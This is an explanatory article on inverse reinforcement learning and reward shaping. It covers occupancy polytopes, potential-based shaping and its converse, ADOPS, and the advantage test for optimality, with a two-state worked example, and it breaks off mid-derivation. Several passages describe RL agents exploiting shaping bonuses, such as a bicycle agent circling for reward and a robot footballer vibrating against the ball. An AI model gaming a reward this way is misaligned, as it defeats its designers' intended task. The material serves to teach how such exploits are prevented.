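# Reward ambiguity: which reward functions make a given policy optimal

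## Rewards, policies and the occupancy polytope

A reward function assigns a number to each action an agent can take in each situation, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much of this reward as possible over time. Reinforcement learning searches for an optimal policy given a reward, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward that observed behaviour maximises. IRL has no unique answer, because many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal.

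The simplest case is a constant reward, which is the same for every action in every situation. Every policy is then optimal because all policies receive the same total reward, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) point out in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Someone who watches an optimal agent therefore can't rule out a constant reward, however long they watch. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that an algorithm that only requires the reward to be consistent with the demonstrations may return a constant one, which doesn't distinguish the demonstrations from worse behaviour.

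Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 1998. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), he noticed then that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called this problem degeneracy and proposed heuristics for choosing among the many rewards that fit that behaviour.

It matters which rewards make a given policy optimal because people who learn rewards from behaviour usually want to use them in a new setting. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists this use among the reasons to recover a reward, since a reward describes an agent's preferences succinctly and stays useful when the new problem differs mildly from the old one, for instance by having extra states. An engineer might collect demonstrations in a simulator for a robot that must work in the real world, where copying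 the demonstrated actions can fail. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, stress that rewards explaining the same demonstrations equally well can lead to different policies in the new setting.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choice. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), a starting distribution p₀, a reward r(s,a) and a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. At each step the agent sees the current state s, chooses an action a and receives r(s,a). The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). Some formulations let the reward depend on s′ as well, but in a fixed environment such a reward can be replaced by its expected value for each state and action without affecting the choice of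 policy, as Grand-Clément (2026) does in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. Grand-Clément proves that for every reward, some deterministic policy without memory does at least as well from every starting state as any other policy, including those that use the agent's whole history.

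The discounted return is the expected value of r(s₀,a₀) + γr(s₁,a₁) + γ²r(s₂,a₂) + …, so a reward that arrives one step later counts for γ times as much. Three functions break the return down by state and action:

- The value V(s) is the expected discounted return from following π, starting in state s.
- The action value Q(s,a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in s once and following π afterwards, so Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′), with the sum running over s′.
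- The advantage is the difference Q(s,a) − V(s). A negative advantage means that a single departure from the policy, by taking a in s, lowers the expected return.

As a small example, suppose there are two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, stay and move. Stay always keeps the agent where it is, and move always takes it to the other state. The discount factor is 1/2, and the agent starts in each state with probability 1/2. A reward is then a list of four numbers, in the order (1,stay), (1,move), (2,stay), (2,move).

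Under the reward (0, 0, 1, 0), which is 1 for staying in state 2 and 0 otherwise, an agent following the policy "move in 1, stay in 2" collects 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 from state 2, so V(2) = 2. From state 1 it collects nothing on the first step and then half the value of state 2, so V(1) = 1. Staying in state 1 for one step before resuming the policy gives Q(1,stay) = 0 + 1/2 · 1 = 1/2, an advantage of −1/2. Moving out of state 2 also gives Q(2,move) = 1/2, an advantage of −3/2.

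### Occupancy measures

The return is an awkward function of the policy. Suppose the agent moves with probability x in state 1 and with probability y in state 2. Under the reward (0, 0, 1, 0) its expected return works out to

(1 − y)(1 + 2x) / (1 + x + y),

and this is with only two states. Grand-Clément shows that the return generally involves products of the policy's probabilities at different states, of higher order as the problem gets longer, so it need not be a concave function of the policy.

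A change of variables removes the awkwardness. Instead of the probability of an action in a state, one records how often the policy ends up taking that action in that state, with early visits counting more. This is the occupancy measure:

μ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor (1 − γ) makes the entries add up to 1. (Some authors leave it out, Grand-Clément among them, and their entries add up to 1/(1 − γ).) The expected reward at time t is the sum of r(s,a) Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) over all pairs. Weighting by γᵗ, adding over time and swapping the order of the two sums gives

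(1 − γ) × return = Σ r(s,a)μ(s,a) = r·μ.

The return is therefore linear in each of μ and r. The constant 1 − γ does not affect which policy is best, so r·μ can serve as the return from here on.

The agent starts in state 1 half the time, and under the policy "move in 1, stay in 2" it then moves at once and never comes back. The pair (1,move) therefore has probability 1/2 at time 0 and 0 afterwards, so μ(1,move) = 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4. The pair (2,stay) has probability 1/2 at time 0 and 1 at every later time, so μ(2,stay) = 1/2 · (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1/2 · 3/2 = 3/4. The agent never uses the other two pairs, so the occupancy measure is (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0). Its product with the reward (0, 0, 1, 0) is 3/4. This agrees with the values above, since the average of V(1) = 1 and V(2) = 2 is 3/2, and half of that is 3/4.

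Which lists of numbers can be occupancy measures? The entries can't be negative, and they have to respect the way the environment moves the agent around. The total frequency of a state s′ has two sources. One is starting there, which contributes (1 − γ)p₀(s′). The other is arriving from some pair (s,a) one step earlier, which contributes P(s′|s,a)μ(s,a), with one more factor of γ for the extra step. For every state s′, then,

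Σ μ(s′,a) = (1 − γ)p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)μ(s,a),

where the left-hand sum runs over actions and the right-hand sum over all state-action pairs. These equations are the flow constraints. In the example there are two:

μ(1,stay) + μ(1,move) = 1/4 + 1/2 [μ(1,stay) + μ(2,move)]

μ(2,stay) + μ(2,move) = 1/4 + 1/2 [μ(2,stay) + μ(1,move)]

Every policy satisfies the flow constraints. The converse holds too: every non-negative μ that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some policy, and one reads that policy back by dividing,

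π(a|s) = μ(s,a) / Σ μ(s,b), with the sum running over the actions b.

The division fails in any state the policy never visits, because the denominator is 0. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) prove that μ determines the policy in every visited state but doesn't constrain it in the others, so many policies can share one occupancy measure. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assign equal probability to every action in unvisited states, a choice they call arbitrary. Policies and occupancy measures correspond one-to-one only when every policy visits every state.

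### The shape of the polytope

The achievable occupancy measures are the solutions to a finite set of linear equations and inequalities, and they form a bounded set because each measure's entries add up to 1. This set is therefore a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, called the occupancy polytope. It depends on the transitions, the starting distribution and the discount factor, but not on the reward.

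The corners of the polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. Wu and colleagues prove this in two steps. First, they show that a deterministic policy's occupancy measure can't be a mixture of two others, so it is a corner. In each state the policy visits, the actions it never takes have frequency 0. Frequencies can't be negative, so both measures in such a mixture would also have 0 there. Their policies would then take the same action as the deterministic policy in every state it visits, so both measures would equal the original. Second, they show that every corner belongs to a deterministic policy. Each corner is the unique maximum of some linear function, whose coefficients assign a reward to each state-action pair. Every reward function has a deterministic optimal policy, so the corner must be that policy's occupancy measure.

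The letters A to D stand for both the example's four deterministic policies and their occupancy measures. The last column gives the return r·μ under the reward (0, 0, 1, 0).

| Policy | In state 1 | In state 2 | μ(1,stay) | μ(1,move) | μ(2,stay) | μ(2,move) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | move | stay | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| B | stay | stay | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| C | stay | move | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
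| D | move | move | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

An occupancy measure here has four entries and must satisfy two flow constraints, so the polytope is a two-dimensional figure in four-dimensional space. The two "move" entries are enough to draw it, since the flow constraints determine the other two. In these coordinates, A is at (1/4, 0), B at (0, 0), C at (0, 1/4) and D at (1/2, 1/2). These are the corners, in order, of a kite, which is symmetric about the line from B to D because swapping the names of the two states swaps A and C. Along each side, the policy is fixed in one state and varies in the other. From A to B, for example, the agent always stays in state 2 and moves less and less often in state 1. Policies at opposite corners differ in both states.

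Mixing occupancy measures is different from mixing policies. If the agent tosses a coin once at the start and follows A or C from then on, its occupancy measure is the midpoint of A and C, which is (3/8, 1/8, 3/8, 1/8). The policy with this occupancy measure stays with probability 3/4 in both states. If the agent instead tosses the coin at every step, it stays with probability 1/2 in both states, and its occupancy measure is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), the midpoint of B and D.

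Every point of a polytope is a mixture of its corners, so every policy has the same occupancy measure as some random choice among deterministic policies, made once at the start. Similar results hold in much larger problems. In *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025) study total reward on general state spaces, in models where the process eventually stops earning reward. They show that, under a uniformity condition, a mixture of d + 1 deterministic policies can match any policy's performance on d rewards at once.

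Finding an optimal policy is now a linear program that maximises r·μ over the polytope. The reward is a direction, and the optimal policies correspond to the points of the polytope furthest in that direction. For most rewards this is a single corner. For example, only A is optimal for the reward (0, 0, 1, 0). If two neighbouring corners are both optimal, so is the whole side between them. A constant reward c makes the entire kite optimal, because the entries of μ add up to 1 and r·μ therefore equals c everywhere. The rewards that make a given corner optimal form a region of reward space called the normal cone. Potential-based shaping accounts for the changes of reward that shift r·μ by the same amount at every point of the polytope.

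The linear program comes with a partner, its dual, which bounds the return from above. Kim and colleagues state both. The unknowns of the dual are numbers v(s), one for each state, and the constraint is v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)v(s′) for every pair (s,a). Multiply each of these inequalities by μ(s,a) and add them up. The flow constraints collapse the terms in v, and what remains is

r·μ ≤ (1 − γ) Σ p₀(s)v(s)

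for every policy. The dual looks for the v that makes this bound as small as possible, and the smallest bound equals the best achievable return. In the example, v = (1, 2) satisfies all four inequalities for the reward (0, 0, 1, 0) and gives the bound 1/2 · (1/2 + 1) = 3/4. Policy A reaches 3/4, so no policy can beat it.

### Two meanings of "optimal"

The linear program compares policies by their return from the starting distribution. A stricter standard requires the highest possible return from every state, including states the agent never reaches. Grand-Clément calls policies that meet the first standard optimal and policies that meet the second uniformly optimal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), however, uses "optimal" for the second standard, whereas Lazzati and Metelli require only the highest return from a single starting state.

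A policy can be optimal from the start without being optimal in every state. If the agent in the two-state example always begins in state 2, policies A and B both stay there forever, so they now share the occupancy measure (0, 0, 1, 0) and the kite becomes a triangle. Under the reward for staying in state 2, both policies are optimal from the start. But if the agent were in state 1, it would stay there under B and earn nothing, while moving would be worth 1, so B is not optimal in every state.

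The rewards that someone can infer from a policy depend on which meaning they choose. For example, the reward (0, 0, 1, 0) can explain B under the first meaning but not under the second. An observer who watches the agent from this start also learns nothing about what it would do in state 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that the rewards that make a policy optimal from its starting state are exactly those that make its actions optimal in the states it visits.

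Under the weaker standard, the average of two optimal policies can be suboptimal, as Grand-Clément illustrates with a five-state problem. From the start state, action 1 leads to a left-hand state and action 2 to a right-hand state. On the left, action 1 leads to the good ending and action 2 to the bad one, and on the right it is the other way round. "Always action 1" and "always action 2" are both optimal from the start state, since each makes its mistake in a state it never visits. Their average, which picks each action with probability 1/2 at every step, reaches the bad ending half the time. Averaging their occupancy measures instead preserves optimality, because the policy recovered from that average picks a side at random and then takes the correct action there.

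The two meanings coincide when the starting distribution gives every state positive probability. They also coincide for any policy that visits every state with positive probability. If such a policy did worse than possible from some state, switching to a better policy on arriving there would increase the return from the start, so the original policy would not be optimal from the start.

*Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) explains that when the starting distribution has no zeros, each corner of the occupancy polytope has exactly one non-zero entry per state, and the policy obtained from the linear program is optimal in every state. If the starting distribution has zeros, the dual no longer determines v in every state, so acting greedily on one of its optimal solutions can be suboptimal. Grand-Clément gives a case where doing so earns a return of 1/4 when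 the best possible is 1/2.

With the uniform start, every policy in the two-state example visits both states. Each row of the table has exactly two non-zero entries, one for each state, and a policy that is optimal for the uniform start is optimal from either state.

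## Changing a reward without changing the best policy

When the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent that starts by acting at random may never reach it, so designers often add smaller bonuses for progress along the way. This practice is called reward shaping. The agent trains on the original reward plus the bonuses, but the designers still want a policy that is optimal for the original reward alone.

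### How bonuses mislead

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it gained reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

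Other bonuses fail in the same way. In *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, Parr (2024) gives the example of a robot footballer that earns a bonus for getting the ball. The robot vibrates against the ball to collect the bonus repeatedly and never tries to score.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* simplify the bicycle example to a row of four states with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1, entering the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each move to the right. A step right followed by a step left now gives a total reward of (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough gets more reward than one that heads for the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move to the left, the round trip again totals −2, as it did originally.

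### The shaping theorem

Klassen's slides take their title from the paper in which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this repair into a general method. The designer chooses a number Φ(s), the potential, for each state and adds

F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward of each transition. Leaving a state of high potential then costs the agent what it gained by getting there, up to discounting. Ng and colleagues proved that this change, potential-based shaping, leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was. With finitely many states and γ < 1, the result holds for every choice of Φ and every environment.

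One proof adds up the bonuses along a trajectory. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, it collects

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first part shrinks to 0 as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). No policy can influence where the agent starts, so all policies lose the same amount. In terms of occupancy measures, r·μ falls by

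(1 − γ) Σ p₀(s)Φ(s)

at every point of the polytope. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this with physics, where the energy it takes to move through certain force fields depends on the end points and not on the path.

Shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it preserves the whole ranking of policies. A policy within 0.01 of the best before shaping is still within 0.01 afterwards. In a fixed environment, the changes that shaping can make to r(s,a) form a subspace with one dimension per state, and this subspace lies inside every normal cone.

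The other proof works state by state. The best achievable action values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s,a) = E[r(s,a) + γ max Q(s′,a′)],

where E averages over the next state s′ and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the average and take it away again inside the maximum:

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[r(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′))].

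This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q − Φ where Q used to be. The equation has only one solution when γ < 1, so the action values under the shaped reward are

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

Since Φ(s) is the same for all actions in a state, the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that the identity also holds for the action values of any fixed policy, whose value V(s) also falls by Φ(s). The advantage Q(s,a) − V(s) is therefore unchanged for every policy, state and action.

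In the two-state example, take the reward (0, 0, 1, 0) and the potential Φ = (1, 2). With γ = 1/2, staying in state 1 adds 1/2 · 1 − 1 = −1/2, and moving from 1 to 2 adds 1/2 · 2 − 1 = 0. Staying in state 2 adds 1/2 · 2 − 2 = −1, and moving from 2 to 1 adds 1/2 · 1 − 2 = −3/2. The added reward is therefore (−1/2, 0, −1, −3/2). Policy A has the occupancy measure (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0), so it loses 3/4 · 1 = 3/4. Policy B has (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0), so it loses 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. C and D also lose 3/4, as does every other policy, because its occupancy measure is a mixture of these four policies' measures. The formula above also gives 1/2 · (1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 2) = 3/4.

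The shaped reward is (−1/2, 0, 0, −3/2), which is also the list of A's advantages. This happens because (1, 2) are the values of policy A. Whenever Φ = V, the shaped reward averages to

r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′) − V(s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Each action that A takes now earns 0, and each departure from A earns a negative reward immediately, so an agent that looks only one step ahead acts optimally. Parr points out that value iteration, an algorithm that starts from values of 0 and repeatedly improves them by looking one step ahead, then finishes in a single round. A designer who knew the optimal values wouldn't need to train the agent, but the result suggests choosing a potential close to those values.

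### Why no other bonus is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates as follows. For any given states, actions and γ, and any bonus F(s,a,s′) that isn't potential-based, *there exist* a transition law and a reward r for which no policy that is optimal for r + F is optimal for r. This environment may be very different from the one the designer has in mind.

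One can prove this by constructing an environment where adding F changes the best policy. Suppose F gives two actions different bonuses for the same transition between states. Let both actions cause that transition with certainty, and choose r so that the action with the smaller bonus has a higher reward, by half the difference between the bonuses. That action is better under r, but adding F makes the other one better.

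If F has no such pair of actions, it depends only on s and s′. Pick a reference state z. Adding a constant to every reward is itself a kind of shaping, with the same potential in every state, so one may assume that F(z,z) = 0. Now try Φ(s) = −F(s,z) as the potential. Since F isn't potential-based, this attempt must fail for some pair of states s₁ and s₂, which means that

F(s₁,s₂) + γF(s₂,z) ≠ F(s₁,z).

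The left-hand side is the bonus for going from s₁ to z through s₂, and the right-hand side is the bonus for going there directly. Build an environment in which the agent chooses between these two routes at s₁ and afterwards stays in z forever. Again choose r to favour the route with the smaller bonus by half the difference. The agent should take that route under r, but under r + F it takes the other. (If some of the three states coincide, the construction needs only small changes.)

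This argument assumes that any state can follow any other. A designer usually knows that some transitions are impossible. In a maze, for instance, the agent can't jump from one end to the other. Jenner and colleagues show that this knowledge often doesn't make more bonuses safe. They assume only that whenever the agent might get from s to either of two next states, one action could take it to the first and a different action to the second. Then in some environment consistent with everything the designer knows, the agent can choose between the two. Under this assumption, potential-based bonuses are still the only ones that preserve the optimal policies for every reward and every environment that the designer considers possible.

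### A bonus that works in one environment

The converse doesn't rule out other bonuses when the designer knows both the environment and the reward. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* says that these other bonuses may yield suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

Suppose the designer of the two-state example adds a bonus b for leaving state 1, which makes the reward (0, b, 1, 0). No potential can produce this bonus. Staying in state 1 must add nothing, so 1/2 · Φ(1) − Φ(1) = 0, which gives Φ(1) = 0. Staying in state 2 must also add nothing, so Φ(2) = 0. Moving between the states then adds nothing either. The table compares the returns r·μ of the four deterministic policies.

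| Policy | Original reward | Shaped with Φ = (1, 2) | With bonus b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (move in 1, stay in 2) | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 + b/4 |
| B (always stay) | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/2 |
| C (stay in 1, move in 2) | 0 | −3/4 | 0 |
| D (always move) | 0 | −3/4 | b/2 |

For positive b, A is optimal as long as 3/4 + b/4 ≥ b/2, which holds up to b = 3. At b = 3, every point on the side of the kite between A and D is optimal. Above 3, only D is optimal, and the agent moves back and forth forever, much like the bicycle. The threshold comes from the choice in state 2. Staying there is worth 2. Under A, state 1 has value b + 1. Leaving state 2 earns nothing at first and then half that value, so leaving is worth (b + 1)/2, which exceeds 2 when b is greater than 3.

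Even a bonus below 3 can do some harm. At b = 2, A is still the only optimal policy, but the bonus raises D's value from 0 to 1, above B's value of 1/2. An agent that hasn't finished learning might therefore settle for a worse policy than it would have without the bonus. Shaping would have kept all four policies in their original order.

Shaping with the potential Φ = (0, 2b) also adds b to the reward for moving from state 1 to state 2, but it subtracts b for every step the agent stays in state 2 and 2b when it leaves. The shaping rewards for going from state 1 to state 2 and directly back therefore sum to b − 1/2 · 2b = 0 after discounting.

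The largest bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged depends on the reward. If staying in state 2 gave a reward of 1/10 instead of 1, A would be optimal only up to b = 3/10. Any positive b changes the best policy if the reward is small enough, even when the transitions stay the same, as Jenner and colleagues' result predicts for a problem where the two actions in each state lead to different places. To choose a safe bonus here, the designer must know something about the reward as well as the transitions.

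*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Besides shaping, the set includes next-state redistribution, which changes how a reward depends on the next state but keeps its average the same.

### Endings, changing potentials and advice about actions

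The sum of the bonuses reduces to −Φ(s₀) only if the trajectory goes on forever. If an episode stops after T steps, the sum also includes γᵀΦ(s_T), which the agent may be able to influence. Suppose the agent chooses between two exits that each end the episode, with a reward of 1 for exit X and 0 for exit Y. With γ = 1/2 and potentials of 0 at X and 4 at Y, the shaped reward for Y is larger by 1/2 · 4 − 1 = 1, so the agent takes the wrong exit. Giving all exits the same potential doesn't solve the problem in general, because γᵀΦ(s_T) still depends on how soon the episode ends.

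The standard remedy is to set the potential to 0 in every terminal state. Grześ showed in 2017 that violating this condition can change the policy the agent learns, according to Bahrpeyma (2026) in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Müller and Kudenko (2025) add in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the condition also applies when the training program cuts an episode off at a time limit. An endless version of the task doesn't need the condition, because the agent would remain in its final state and collect γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T) at every step, and these bonuses would cancel the leftover term exactly.

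Designers may also want to revise the potential during training, for example as the agent's estimates of the values improve. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe if each bonus combines the old potential of the state the agent leaves with the new potential of the state it enters:

γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s).

The terms then cancel as before and leave −Φ₀(s₀). Bahrpeyma describes how this can fail in programs that store past transitions and train on them repeatedly. If the program updates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old value for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. Using the current potential for both states restores a valid shaping bonus, although the agent then learns from a series of different shaped rewards instead of one.

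A designer with advice about actions, such as "move when in state 1", may want the potential to depend on the action as well as the state. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan analyzed this case in 2003. With a bonus of γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a), the discounted bonuses sum to −Φ(s₀,a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. The action values become Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a), so the action with the highest shaped value may no longer be the best one. In the two-state example, policy A has Q(1,stay) = 1/2 and Q(1,move) = 1. Advice to move, in the form Φ(1,stay) = 0 and Φ(1,move) = 1, changes these values to 1/2 and 0, which makes moving look worse than staying. The agent must therefore add Φ(s,a) back to its action values before it chooses an action, as *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes.

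The same paper describes a more ambitious method, proposed by Harutyunyan and colleagues in 2015, that converts any bonus R(s,a,s′) into a potential that depends on state, action and time. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues proved that the conversion preserves the best first action of a trajectory but that later actions may be suboptimal.

### Shaping and the speed of learning

The shaping theorem concerns which policies are best, not how quickly an agent finds them. Wiewiora (2003) explains how shaping affects learning in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a table of estimated action values. After each step it computes an error, r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a), and adds a fraction of that error to the entry for the action it took.

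Consider two Q-learning agents. One starts with the table Q₀ and receives the shaping bonus. The other starts with Q₀ + Φ and receives no bonus. Suppose they have the same experiences and have so far made the same total changes Δ to their tables. On the next step the first agent's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s′,a′) + Δ(s′,a′)] − Q₀(s,a) − Δ(s,a).

The second agent gets no bonus, but its table contains an extra Φ(s′) inside the maximum and an extra Φ(s) in the entry it subtracts, so its error is the same. The two agents therefore make the same change on this step and, by induction, on every step, so their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Any rule that picks actions using only the differences between their values gives the same action probabilities with either table. Such rules include always taking the action with the highest value, taking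 it except for an occasional random action, and softmax, which gives actions with higher values higher probabilities.

Wiewiora concludes that in a problem with finitely many states, one should put the potential into the initial table of values. He also warns that a poor potential can slow learning. When the agent has to find a goal, initial values that are too low can make the search take exponentially long in the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, the search time stays polynomial if the initial values are too high.

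Ng and colleagues tested shaping on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent tries to step in one of four directions, succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise moves in a random direction. Each step gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. An attempted step towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress, so from d squares away the agent needs roughly d/0.8 steps. Ng and colleagues therefore used −d/0.8 as the potential, which is −10 for a state eight squares from the goal. They also tried half that amount.

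In a second task, the agent had to visit four numbered flags in order and then the goal. The potential was −(5 − n − 0.5)t/5, where n is the number of flags already collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. It rises from −0.9t at the start to −0.1t after the fourth flag. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate. They report that potentials like these, built from distances and subgoals, can substantially reduce learning time.

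A good potential can still fail if the initial values don't suit it. Müller and Kudenko gave a Q-learning agent on a 25-by-25 grid the best possible potential, the optimal values. When every entry in the agent's table started at 1 or at −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. When the entries started at 0, it converged fast but took much longer to settle down, and shifting the starting value by 0.01 fixed this.

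The reason is that the agent compares a new experience with its initial estimate. If all estimates start at the same number Q₀, the first update raises an action's estimate only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. If Q₀ is too high, trying even a good action lowers its estimate, so the agent keeps trying others. If Q₀ is too low, the estimate of whatever the agent tries first rises, so the agent sticks with it. Müller and Kudenko propose adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, which adds b to every reward except on the final step. (This b is a shift applied everywhere, unlike the bonus for leaving state 1.) They set b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where r is the reward for an ordinary step.

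They tested this on a grid with γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, trying several shifts with initial values of −1, 0 and 1. For each initial value, only the formula's shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. With a reward of −1 at every step instead, runs with the formula's shift either converged very quickly or not at all. When the initial value is 0, this shift lowers the potential of every non-terminal state by 20, which adds 20 to the bonus for ending an episode, even when it ends at the time limit. Some agents got stuck returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out.

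The shift also matters for agents that use neural networks. In Mountain Car, where the agent must rock a car out of a valley and gets a reward of -1 per step, the agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and learned the best policies with 1. In Cart Pole, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, shifts of 0 or below sped up learning and positive shifts ruined it. In theory, none of these shifts affects which policy is best, as long as the potential is 0 at the end of each episode.

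A bad potential only slows learning, so the designer can take the potential from an unreliable source. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) use a small vision language model. Given a description of the goal and two images of the environment, the model picks the image that looks closer to success. They fit a score to these preferences, scale it to between 0 and 0.9, and use it as the potential, with 0 in terminal states. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the final step still earns a positive reward after shaping. In simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way needed less experience, even though the model's labels were sometimes wrong. If the score were the reward itself, the same errors could change which policy is optimal.

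### Preserving the best policy without a potential

The bonuses designers most want to use are often not potential-based. A common example is a curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states and shrinks as they become familiar. Such bonuses help in games where rewards are rare, but an agent can learn to seek novelty instead of doing the task. One way to make them safe is to subtract the whole bonus at the end of each episode, adjusted for discounting. Another is to fade it out during training.

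Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found that these methods fail in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent rarely earns any points by chance. Their baseline was an agent with an ordinary curiosity bonus and nothing to keep the bonus from changing the best policy. When the bonus was taken back at the end of the episode, the agent never scored. Undoing an early bonus at the last step requires dividing it by γ raised to the length of the episode, so with γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps the penalty is about 23,000 times the bonus. Taking each bonus back after one step worked better but still did significantly worse than the baseline (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031 for its two versions). Fading the bonus out worked well at first, but performance collapsed around the middle of training, when the bonus reached zero.

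ADOPS corrects the bonus only where the bonus would change the agent's choice. The agent separately estimates the task reward and the bonus it can expect. If an action is worse for the task but the bonus would make it look at least as good, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action looks worse again. If an action is good for the task but the bonus would make it look bad, ADOPS raises the bonus.

In the two-state example, the ideal version of this rule, which uses the true optimal values, leaves a bonus of up to 3 for moving out of state 1 almost unchanged. For b = 5, staying in state 2 is worth 2 but leaving is worth (5 + 1)/2 = 3, so the rule subtracts slightly more than 1 from the reward for leaving. The final reward is about (0, 5, 1, −1), with A just ahead of D. Potential-based shaping with the same bonus of 5 would subtract 5 for each step that stays in state 2 and 10 for leaving it.

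All versions of ADOPS scored significantly higher in Montezuma's Revenge than the earlier protective methods. The best version, which introduces the correction gradually because the agent's early estimates are poor, also beat the unprotected baseline (p = 0.038). But the guarantee for ADOPS is more conditional than the one for potential-based shaping, which requires no knowledge of values. The ADOPS proof assumes that the values are exact and that training never ends at a policy that changing one action in one state would clearly improve.

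## Testing whether a reward makes a policy optimal

A designer can add a potential-based bonus without checking anything, because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. For any other reward, the designer has to test whether a given policy is optimal. Comparing it with every alternative would take too long, since 20 states with 5 actions each allow 5²⁰ deterministic policies, or about 95 trillion. The standard test needs only one number for each action the policy doesn't take, or 80 in this case.

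### The advantage test

The test has three steps:

1. Evaluate the policy by solving V = r_π + γP_πV. Here r_π lists the expected reward the policy earns in each state, and P_π is the matrix of its transition probabilities from state to state. Because γ < 1, there is always exactly one solution, V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹r_π.
2. Compute the advantage of every action in every state, r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′) − V(s).
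3. Check that no advantage is positive. If none is, the policy is optimal from every state. If any is, the policy is not.

The same test works for policies that randomise. V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions the policy takes, so the advantages of those actions average to 0. If none is positive, each must be 0. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the test in this form, requiring advantages of 0 for the actions a policy takes and at most 0 for the others.

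In the two-state example, take policy A (move in 1, stay in 2) and a general reward (a, b, c, d), in the usual order (1,stay), (1,move), (2,stay), (2,move). From state 2 the agent collects c forever, so V(2) = 2c. From state 1 it collects b and then half of V(2), so V(1) = b + c. The two actions that A doesn't take have the advantages

(1,stay): a + (b + c)/2 − (b + c) = a − (b + c)/2

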